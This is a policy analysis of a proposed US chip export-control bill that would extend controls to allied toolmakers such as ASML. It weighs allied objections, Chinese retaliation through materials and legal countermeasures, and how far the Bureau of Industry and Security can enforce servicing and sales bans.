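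Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a Politico report relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

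Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML, and Zeiss has warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies. France has less at stake commercially, but its trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, told Bloomberg that "all European Union instruments remain available". He added that Paris wouldn't react impulsively, according to the Global Times article *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026). Chinese state media have covered the split eagerly, but the quotations come from Western news agencies.

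Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reported that Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. President Macron, standing beside Jetten, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. These statements may have come too late to stop the bill, which Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) judged almost certain to pass as long as it remained tied to the defence budget. Sjoerdsma has said the cabinet is preparing for that, and wants a joint European response if it happens.

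### Japan and South Korea

Neither Japan nor South Korea has fought the bill in public the way the Netherlands has, although both have a lot to lose.

The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen and Advantest, a test-equipment maker, all sell to Chinese fabs. To match the American rules, Japan would have to tighten its own controls. Japan has long experience of Chinese pressure. In 2010, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim, China held up shipments of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and coatings. In 2024, Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that new chip controls could lead Beijing to cut off minerals that carmakers need. The Japanese government might prefer to negotiate quietly to limit the damage, even if it disagrees with the bill.

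The current American product rules don't exempt South Korea, so its toolmakers are already subject to the kind of American controls that the Dutch object to. Samsung and SK Hynix also need annual American licences to supply their fabs in China, which gives Seoul a good reason not to annoy the Commerce Department. Those fabs depend on foreign toolmakers for servicing, so a badly written ban could hurt them. But the bill would also hold back CXMT and YMTC, the Chinese competitors of Samsung and SK Hynix. Seoul could reasonably ask for firm exemptions for its own companies and leave the argument about sovereignty to the Europeans.

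### Washington's reply

The bill's supporters say the allies have had years to act. The United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan since at least the Biden administration, and has usually tightened its own rules first and given the two countries time to follow. Servicing is the clearest remaining gap between American and allied controls. According to ChinaTalk, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are not allowed to service tools in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. The allied companies also sell the Chinese companies that Washington has restricted much more equipment than the American companies do.

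ChinaTalk puts the allied companies' income from servicing in China at up to 25 percent of revenue. That is almost certainly too high, because servicing and upgrades worldwide made up 25.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and China accounts for only part of that. The complaint about unequal treatment is still valid if the share is smaller.

Šefčovič replies that European controls work and that there is "no leakage". The two sides are partly talking about different things. European officials may well be enforcing their rules properly, but the Americans object that the rules permit too much. An ASML engineer's legal repair of a scanner at an advanced fab, for example, doesn't count as leakage under Dutch law. Still, the Zeiss lenses reported in China's own scanner are hard to reconcile with "no leakage", unless they left Europe before the controls applied or inside machines that ASML sold legally.

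American officials are also partly to blame for the slow talks. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments, restricted travel to Wassenaar Arrangement meetings and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals. A 150-day deadline is short for an agreement this technical, especially if few people in Washington know how to write one.

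### The 1982 pipeline dispute

The United States tried something similar during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were helping to build a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

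Europe's governments were sympathetic about Poland but furious about the order, which Reagan had issued with little consultation. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts. When the French subsidiary of an American company hesitated, the French government ordered it to ship its compressors. The United States responded by cutting several European companies off from American goods. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

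One case from that summer is particularly relevant to ASML. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver seismic sensors to a French buyer because of Reagan's order. The buyer sued, and in September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver, holding that international law gave the United States no right to control the exports of a company incorporated in the Netherlands.

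ChinaTalk uses the pipeline as a warning but gives three reasons why the MATCH Act might turn out differently:

- Reagan's order was sudden, while the MATCH Act follows years of negotiation.
- The allies have already tolerated some American jurisdiction over their chipmaking tools.
- European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their national security, because it would make them less dependent on oil from the Middle East. A ban on selling tools to China mainly threatens the profits of a few companies.

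The first point is right, though years of talks don't amount to consent. The second is weaker than it looks. The Netherlands and Japan have accepted that the United States may stop their companies' tools from reaching China through other countries, such as Malaysia, but they have never accepted that it may stop a shipment that leaves their own ports with their own government's permission. The third understates ASML's importance. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, and many European politicians see it as the continent's main source of influence over the technology industry.

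The biggest difference from 1982 is probably that Washington has more leverage. European companies then already had much of the equipment and knowledge they needed to fill their orders, but ASML needs American components for every machine it builds, including those it sells to Taiwan and South Korea. It could lose much more by defying Washington than it could earn in China. Reagan could also end the sanctions on his own, whereas a president couldn't repeal the MATCH Act.

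Europeans also resented that the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while trying to stop their pipeline. Similarly, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) points out that American companies can still sell China some advanced AI chips. It is hard to persuade Dutch ministers that old scanners are too dangerous to sell to China when Nvidia is allowed to sell processors there.

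### Could the allies refuse, block or sue?

The allies could refuse to match the American rules and let Washington impose them. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose the same sales either way, but if China retaliated, the Dutch and Japanese governments could say that the decision wasn't theirs. The disadvantage is that American officials would then decide every licence, including those for repairs.

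The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws, and the European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the list. But when the EU invoked the statute after the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market. ASML would face the same choice with more at stake, and a blocking order would expose it to penalties at home as well as in the United States.

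The EU could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows it to impose tariffs and other restrictions on a country that puts economic pressure on a member state. First, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must agree that coercion is taking place. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a Global Trade Policy Observatory paper, argues that this vote stops the process before anyone discusses a response, because governments hesitate to make the accusation. The Netherlands and the five governments that backed it on 30 November represent about 45 percent of the population and would need at least nine more countries to join them. The procedure can take about six months, longer than the original bill's 150-day deadline, although the EU could start before the deadline expired.

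ASML would have little chance of successfully challenging the controls in an American court, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The EU or Japan could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the United States would argue that the controls protect its national security. If it lost, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, and the case would remain unresolved indefinitely. The *Sensor* judgment suggests that a Chinese customer might do better in a Dutch court. A ruling that ASML had to deliver a scanner would put the company in a very difficult position, but ASML would still need the American parts.

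The allies could match some of the rules more easily than these options suggest. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both adopted national controls on goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't cover, although CSIS says they cannot control such goods and that new controls would need a lot of work by their legislatures. The Dutch government has since widened its list several times by ministerial regulation. It already requires a licence for every immersion scanner the bill is likely to cover, so it could meet much of that provision by refusing more licences.

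Company-wide bans would be harder. Dutch officials control machines by their technical features and have no equivalent of the American Entity List to stop a supplier from sending an ordinary cleaning tool to SMIC. The government also prefers to judge each application separately, according to IO+, while the Act would require it to refuse nearly all of them.

The 2024 episode therefore seems the best guide. If the Act passes, the Dutch will probably protest, then tighten their own rules on immersion scanners and servicing enough to claim they match the American ones, and bargain over the rest. Washington would have good reason to accept this, because it could then rely on Dutch officials to enforce the controls.

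### What other cooperation is at stake?

The most important control on China's chip industry, the block on EUV sales, depends on the Dutch. No Dutch politician is proposing to lift it, and Šefčovič has offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". A resentful ally is more likely to cooperate slowly than to reverse its existing controls. It might share less intelligence about smugglers or wait a year before adding a new type of machine to its control list.

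ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would do much harm to relations with allies, because they have put up with American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, and a change to export-control law is minor by comparison. But CSIS reports that those disputes have made cooperation with Washington less popular, especially when it requires legal changes. European governments may also worry that if they don't comply, the United States will raise tariffs or withhold weapons and intelligence.

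The Netherlands joined an American-led pact on chip supply chains in June, the same month that Sjoerdsma went to Washington to oppose the bill. So far, the dispute hasn't stopped the two governments from working together. But the United States wants allies to help with many other things, such as finding sources of minerals outside China and keeping AI chips from smugglers. Allies that expect Washington to overrule them whenever they disagree have less reason to commit money and staff to joint projects.

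### China's limits on materials

China's commerce ministry warned in April that the bill would severely disrupt the world's chip supply chains and promised to take "necessary measures". It named none, but it has a record to judge by. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment* lists most of the measures since 2024. In several cases China acted within days of a Western one:

| Chinese measure | Date | What came shortly before |
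|---|---|---|
| Licences for exports of gallium and germanium | July 2023 | Dutch rule on immersion scanners |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | US rules on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including terbium, dysprosium and yttrium | April 2025 | US tariffs |
| Licences for some foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | US Affiliates Rule |
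| Suspension of the December 2024 ban and October 2025 rules for a year, and partial suspension of the April 2025 limits | November 2025 | US–China trade truce |

China had probably prepared these measures in advance, since such rules take time to write, but the timing suggests that it chose to use them in response. The October 2025 rules copied the American method by covering some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, with special scrutiny of those used to make advanced chips.

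The November 2025 suspensions were due to end in November 2026, while Congress was negotiating the defence bill. China kept its licence requirement for gallium, germanium and antimony during the suspensions, so it can slow shipments without announcing a new ban.

Chinese companies produce nearly all the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium, so the effects showed up quickly in trade figures. China exported more than five tonnes of gallium products in July 2023, as buyers stocked up, and none in August, the first month of licensing. Germanium cost a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 and nearly $5,000 by September 2025. The price of yttrium oxide in Europe rose from about $6 a kilogram in January 2025 to about $270 in November, while the price in China stayed near $7. The limits on rare earths also stopped factories. Ford closed a plant in Chicago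 for a week in May 2025 because it couldn't get enough rare-earth magnets.

Toolmakers need several of these materials. Yttrium oxide coats the walls of etching chambers so that the plasma doesn't erode them and drop particles on the wafer. The motors that move wafers inside a scanner use powerful magnets, which contain dysprosium or terbium to keep their strength when hot. Gallium goes into lasers and power electronics. Photonic fabs use germanium for light detectors, so a ban would also hurt makers of optical links.

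The price of these materials hardly matters to a toolmaker. If an etching machine needed 10 kg of yttrium oxide, even the November 2025 price would add only $2,700 to the cost of a machine that sells for millions. Running out would be much worse, because a toolmaker can't ship a machine without its coating or magnets. Large toolmakers can keep several months' supply, but the small companies that make coated parts and motors may not be able to. China could also hurt AI chipmakers abroad by withholding these materials, while appearing to act only against toolmakers.

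Each time China restricts rare earth exports, the next restriction becomes less effective. After 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. But that took about a decade, so China's hold on these materials should last well beyond the MATCH Act's first deadline.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes billions of simple chips, many for cars, and sells them for a few cents each. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the same restrictions to Nexperia.

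The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, and an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it feared that managers were moving technology and production out of Europe. CSIS notes that American pressure also played a part. US officials had told the Dutch earlier in the year that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid the restrictions.

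China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut off supplies to car plants around the world, including Honda's in Mexico. In November China began to allow exports of chips for civilian use, and the Dutch suspended their order.

The Nexperia dispute helps predict who would suffer if the MATCH Act led to retaliation. The United States wrote the rule, but China's countermeasure hit a Dutch company and its customers. CSIS sees a similar risk for the Netherlands now, because each EU country enforces its own export controls, so Beijing can single one out. The Nexperia dispute wasn't a response to controls on tools, however, and an open fight between the company's Dutch and Chinese managers prolonged it.

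### The rules of April 2026

China has also given itself more legal tools. Its cabinet, the State Council, issued two sets of regulations dated 7 April 2026, five days after the MATCH Act's introduction in the House. One of them, Order No. 834, involves more than 15 government agencies and allows legal action against companies that officials believe are harming China's supply chains, according to The Next Web. The other allows countermeasures when a foreign law that reaches beyond its country's borders violates international law and harms Chinese interests, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

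These join blocking rules from 2021, under which China can forbid companies to obey a foreign law and let those who lose money sue for compensation. IO+ warns that a servicing ban would expose ASML to such claims. A Shanghai fab with a service contract could argue that ASML had broken the contract to comply with an American law that China doesn't recognise. A Chinese court could then order ASML's local subsidiary to pay. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, not counting any such claims.

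China has reasons to use these powers sparingly. Its fabs still want ASML's machines and engineers, and a company that expects to lose its assets in China has little reason to stay. Threatening to use the powers is therefore most useful before a servicing ban takes effect. After a ban, China would have less to lose by using them.

### Why mature-node tools would provoke more

Controls on advanced tools affect a small number of Chinese fabs, most of which have been under American restrictions for years. A ban on all new 300 mm tools would also affect fabs that supply Chinese manufacturers such as carmakers and appliance makers. Many of these fabs belong to local governments that borrowed to build them and expect jobs in return.

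American officials have described the existing controls as narrow measures to protect national security. A ban on tools for 65 nm chips is much harder to describe that way, and Chinese leaders could reasonably take it as an attempt to hold back the whole economy. It would also remove one of their reasons for restraint, which is that China might lose its remaining access to mature-node equipment if it retaliated strongly.

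China could also respond in the same sector by limiting exports of mature chips, as it did with Nexperia's. It makes many of the mature chips that foreign companies use, and those companies would have trouble replacing them quickly.

Beijing might respond mildly to a ban on mature-node tools if it decided that the ban helped its own policy. Chinese toolmakers would gain from the ban, and Beijing already requires fabs to buy half of their new equipment at home. A mild response seems more likely for cleaning and etching tools than for scanners, which Chinese companies can't yet replace. It seems least likely if the rules also stopped repairs, because that would reduce current production.

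### Would a law provoke less retaliation than an order?

ChinaTalk suggests that China might react less strongly to an act of Congress than to an order from the president. China often retaliates to have something to trade away in negotiations. That worked in November 2025, when the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its own measures. A president can't trade away a law, so retaliation would gain Beijing less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that being able to refer things "to the Hill" is very useful in talks with China.

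ChinaTalk cites two precedents for Congress limiting what a president could concede. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union over its restrictions on emigration, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 committed the United States to keep supplying Taiwan with weapons. U.S. relations with the Soviet Union and China survived these limits.

The first precedent, the Jackson–Vanik amendment, is a poor one. The Soviet Union responded by cancelling a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975, and it let far fewer Jews emigrate that year than in 1973, though the numbers had started to fall before the amendment became law. The Taiwan Relations Act fits better, because China went on to build a relationship with the United States. But China still punishes American arms companies for sales to Taiwan, long after it must have given up hope of changing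 the law.

China also retaliates to deter others, and a law wouldn't remove that motive. The MATCH Act would also leave the president some discretion, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Officials would still decide how strictly to read the law and whether an ally's controls were good enough. Under the later House versions, they could also grant licences despite the presumption of denial. Chinese negotiators would know about this discretion. They might also react differently depending on whether President Trump openly opposed the measure or signed it willingly.

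Even if the argument is right about the United States, it doesn't apply to the allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have five to ten months, depending on the version of the bill and any extension, to decide whether to adopt the controls. During that time, China would have more to gain from pressuring them than from pressuring Washington, because they could still refuse.

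## Could controls be enforced on so many machines?

Even if every ally adopted the wider controls, officials would still have to know where the machines went. They can track EUV lithography machines fairly well because only ASML makes them and its engineers maintain each one throughout its life. ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use and 26 retired by customers, with none in China, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The company says it can detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers can't move one without its help.

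Even so, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML's leaders in April 2026 whether an EUV machine had reached China. Officials later told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped EUV-related equipment there, which ASML denies. The officials provided no documents and didn't claim to have proof of a working machine. Mature-node tools come from many companies, number in the thousands and can change owners several times, so a similar dispute over one of them would be much harder to resolve.

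### How many machines there are

A figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China, still circulating in 2026, dates from November 2023. ASML's China president, Shen Bo, gave it to the Chinese news site TMTPost for *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). The count includes measuring machines as well as scanners.

ASML has delivered several hundred more since then. China bought about 250 lithography machines in 2024 alone, according to the House Select Committee's data. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts China's share of ASML's machines at 33 percent in 2025, which suggests at least another hundred. If Chinese fabs have scrapped few old machines, ASML's installed base in China is now probably between 1,800 and 2,000.

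The other large toolmakers sell far more machines than ASML, though they don't publish unit counts. The five largest toolmakers sold roughly $28 billion of new equipment in China in 2024, and the four besides ASML accounted for about $20 billion of that. At $5–10 million per machine, $20 billion is 2,000 to 4,000 machines. Three years at that pace would add 6,000 to 12,000, not counting machines from Nikon, Canon, Screen and the many smaller suppliers.

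The number of fabs where a machine could end up is also growing. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that almost 60 percent of the mature-node fabs that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China.

Mature-node tools can also run for decades. A fab that upgrades its production line often sells the old machines to a dealer, who refurbishes and resells them. The original toolmaker may play no part in the sale, and may only learn where a machine went when the new owner asks for spare parts. The location tracking that the Select Committee proposed would help with new machines, but not with the thousands already sold without it.

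### What service engineers do

A scanner drifts out of adjustment as its lenses heat up and its moving parts wear. Engineers measure the errors, recalibrate the machine and replace parts before they fail. Shen said that even a short stoppage is expensive because an ASML scanner can process more than 300 wafers an hour. He said customers often call ASML's staff at two or three in the morning. At the end of 2023, ASML had more than 1,600 employees in mainland China, some of them in research, along with 12 warehouse and logistics centres and a repair centre. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside Chinese fabs.

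Estimates of what would happen without this help vary widely. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines in China's advanced fabs would stop working within a year. *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that chipmaking tools degrade so quickly that a servicing ban matters more than a sales ban. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but doesn't say how long they would last.

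ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop operating. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and some of the work goes to Chinese subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, these workers would still be in China, and the fabs could offer them higher salaries. ASML does send some specialists from the Netherlands for difficult repairs, and losing them would hurt the fabs more.

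Replacing parts would be harder than replacing people. The laser in a DUV scanner fires thousands of pulses a second, and parts of it need regular replacement. Most come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many other parts. Lenses are probably the hardest to replace, since even China's flagship scanner reportedly relies on Zeiss.

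After October 2022, American companies stopped all on-site and remote support at China's advanced fabs. Yet SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm line, has continued to operate, expand and improve its yields, according to McGuire, who credits allied tools and engineers. The fab may also have had a large stock of American spare parts. But if it still relied on American etchers and inspection tools, losing their makers' support didn't shut it down within three years. Scanners may be harder to keep running without their maker's support, and ASML has never stopped servicing them there.

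Fabs could also take parts from broken machines. Suppose a scanner has ten parts that China can't replace, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If engineers didn't share parts between machines, only 35 percent of the scanners would work after a year (0.9¹⁰). If they could move parts freely, they could keep about 90 percent running, because only about a tenth of each type of part would have failed. After five years, they could keep 59 percent running (0.9⁵).

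The result would probably fall between these extremes. Engineers can move a pump from one scanner to another much more easily than a lens, and competing fabs may not want to share parts. The example helps explain why forecasts differ so much. A country with nearly 2,000 ASML machines has a large store of parts, and anyone who considers each machine on its own will overlook this and expect a quick collapse.

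A servicing ban would affect advanced chips first, because a scanner that has drifted by a few nanometres could ruin a multipatterned 7 nm wafer but still print a good 65 nm one. Chinese companies could move their worst scanners to less demanding work and keep the best for AI chips. A ban that covered only advanced fabs would therefore cause most of the intended disruption. Extending it to mature-node fabs would remove some of the spare machines and parts that advanced fabs could use.

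Governments could enforce a ban on parts more easily than a ban on expertise, because parts have to cross a border, where customs officers can stop them. ASML would withdraw its staff if the law required it, but neither Washington nor The Hague could do much about a Chinese engineer who left ASML to work for SMIC. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers under the MATCH Act if ASML could no longer service the scanners that use them. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than it has to.

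### How machines reach the wrong fab

Controls on particular buyers often fail because a company can create a new buyer faster than BIS can list it. McGuire testified that GTX Semiconductor was created to get around restrictions on its parent, ICRD, which is on the Entity List, and that several unlisted fabs linked to Huawei stand across the street from listed ones. Suppliers may have no legal reason to refuse an order from an unlisted company, even if they are suspicious of its owners.

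Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS had added no companies to the list between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. BIS added 465 entries in 2023. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was criticising a Republican administration, but her claim is easy to check because BIS publishes every addition.

A machine can also reach a restricted fab after a legal sale. SMIC has several new fabs that it describes as 28 nm plants, and McGuire says there is evidence that they are working on more advanced chips. If so, SMIC could use the equipment for those chips without moving it. Some SMIC subsidiaries are on the Entity List but face looser licensing rules than their parent, so they can still receive tools that the company's advanced fabs can't. American law requires a licence to transfer a controlled machine from one of these fabs to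 another, but an official would normally have to visit both to detect the transfer. Neighbouring fabs could also pass half-finished wafers back and forth without moving any machine.

Resale gives a machine another owner, often in another country. The exporter usually relies on a signed statement about who will use the machine and for what, and either the first buyer or a later one can lie. The Select Committee's plan to limit sales to final users would remove some middlemen, but it would not stop a final user from selling the machine two years later.

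### The Applied Materials case

The biggest recent penalty in this field was over shipments to SMIC and had little to do with hidden buyers. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over shipments of ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials*, 2026).

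BIS told Applied in a 2020 letter that it needed a licence for certain exports, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied started building machines in the United States, then sent them with additional parts to its subsidiary in South Korea, which finished and tested them and shipped them to SMIC without an American licence. BIS counted 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million.

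Applied believed that the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products, which might put them outside American jurisdiction. BIS rejected this because production had started in the United States and the Korean work added few or no foreign parts. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The company must also carry out two audits, and it could lose its export privileges for three years if it breaks the agreement. The employees and executives responsible have left the company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

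Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

This case should have been easy to investigate, because the seller was a large American company with detailed records and the buyer was China's best-known chipmaker. Even so, the settlement came three and a half years after the last shipment, and SMIC had presumably been using the machines for years by then.

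A countrywide rule wouldn't have prevented the argument either, because Applied and BIS disagreed about whether the machines were American, not about who was buying them. The foreign direct product rules of December 2024 deal with this problem more directly because they also cover foreign-made tools shipped from South Korea.

Whether such a penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. If a toolmaker keeps half the price of a machine as gross profit, an illegal sale of value *V* gains it 0.5*V*. With a fine of 2*V*, the sale pays only if

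*p × 2V < 0.5V*

where *p* is the probability of a penalty. The company therefore loses on average if BIS catches more than one illegal sale in four. That seems likely enough for a company like Applied, which also has much more to lose from a ban on exports. It seems much less likely for a small dealer who can close one company and open another.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS has a smaller annual budget than the price of ASML's most expensive machine. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Most of the proposed increase would go to that part of the agency:

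| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not provide all of the funding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions, and the agency received about three quarters of the money. It has still expanded abroad, from 12 export control officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), to the 25 Kessler cited, though his figure may include other kinds of staff.

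These people also police much more than chipmaking. The convictions listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 include cases about guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, so the agency can punish companies when it builds a case. It is weaker at finding out what happens to goods after they arrive.

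BIS monitors exported goods through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer is using them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 62 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. American companies made nearly 1.8 million exports there in fiscal 2024, so BIS checked about one in 10,000. Most exports are harmless and don't need a visit, but even 174 visits would be few for thousands of new chipmaking tools. One visit to a fab could cover many machines, however.

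The inspector general also found poor follow-up. Of 642 checks over five years, 99 were still open in BIS's computer system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Another 38 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, staff hadn't put the Chinese companies on a watch list. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the system doesn't send reminders. BIS has agreed to fix the problems, which should cost far less than hiring hundreds of agents.

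Beijing can also stop the checks. Before October 2022 the Chinese government hadn't allowed one in more than two years, an official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The inspector general's count includes earlier checks, but those were presumably mostly in Hong Kong. China began to cooperate when BIS threatened to put companies on the Entity List if it couldn't complete a check within 60 days. That threat is weaker against a company that wider controls have already cut off, so Beijing might respond to a new law by ending the checks again.

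### Would BIS have too many licences to process?

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, 20 percent fewer than its yearly average for 2019–2023. Each application took 62 days on average, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. The agency points out that this is well under the 90-day legal limit and little different from 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

Chip companies report much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed American technology exporters in early 2026, and 56 percent said their reviews averaged more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for companies that listed China as a main market and 135 for the others. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply. But the survey and BIS's average can both be right, because BIS's figure covers exports of every kind to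 every country and excludes pending applications.

Staff losses are part of the problem. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, puts turnover at BIS at nearly 20 percent. Several companies told CSIS that BIS lacks enough people who understand semiconductors. Others said that license applications for China seemed to be waiting for a decision from the agency's leaders, a delay that new staff wouldn't fix. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has urged BIS to plan its long-term staffing, which it hasn't done since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

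By the estimate above, the three American toolmakers sold China perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 machines in 2024. If every new machine needed its own application, wider controls would add only 5 to 10 percent to BIS's workload. The increase would be roughly 7 to 14 percent if the allies refused to adopt the controls and BIS had to license ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines as well. The actual increase would be smaller, because companies could put several machines on one application and many wouldn't apply if they expected a refusal.

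Servicing could create more work. If 10,000 installed machines each needed one licence a year for parts and repairs, BIS would have a third more applications to process, though companies could combine applications by fab. Repairs are also more urgent than new orders, and a fab with a broken scanner can't wait 210 days for a part. Unless BIS approved routine repairs in advance, a licence requirement would often have the same effect as a ban.

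American companies also have fewer chances to ask what the rules mean. BIS has reportedly cut most of its meetings with industry advisory committees since 2025, and half of the companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026) said this had hurt them moderately or severely. This matters for enforcement because large toolmakers do most of the daily screening of buyers, and one that misunderstands a rule may ship a restricted machine by mistake.

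### Are countrywide rules easier to police?

McGuire argues that countrywide controls are easier to apply than lists and leave far less room for diversion inside China. This is probably right for whole machines. Under a list, an exporter has to know who owns the buyer, who owns that owner, and whether the machine will stay where it is. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that the Affiliates Rule extended controls to tens of thousands of additional companies during the short time it was in effect. A countrywide rule removes the need to trace ownership or check whether the machine will be moved.

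The Select Committee's 300 mm rule would cover many more machines than today's controls, but officials wouldn't have to decide whether a fab's 28 nm line was really a 14 nm line. Setting up new subsidiaries would also no longer help Chinese companies buy covered tools, since no Chinese company could get them.

Foreign-owned fabs would be different if Congress kept their exemption, because officials would have to make sure that their machines weren't moved. That looks manageable, because the fabs belong to a few large companies, such as Samsung and TSMC, that have a lot to lose in the United States, and BIS already controls the fabs' capacity and technology level through licences.

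The bigger problem is that diversion would move to other countries. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, even though the United States restricts exports of such servers to the whole country. Russia faces much broader American controls than China, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS needs to strengthen its end-use checks to stop restricted shipments to Russia.

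Chipmaking tools are harder to smuggle than servers. A lithography scanner is enormous, must be transported carefully and usually needs its maker's engineers to install it. ASML would notice if a customer in Malaysia ordered a scanner without a fab to put it in. An ordinary second-hand etcher is easier to move, and a dealer's engineers may be able to install it. Countrywide rules should therefore work best on new lithography machines and worst on older tools, which also contribute least to advanced chips.

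Parts are the hardest items to control with a countrywide rule. The Select Committee would extend the rule to components and consumables, but fabs and toolmakers buy many thousands of different ones. Pumps, valves and power supplies also go into machines that have nothing to do with chips, so a ban on everything useful to a fab would hit other industries. If officials allowed those other sales, they would again have to check who each buyer was. Yet a servicing ban depends on stopping parts, especially if Chinese engineers can do the repairs.

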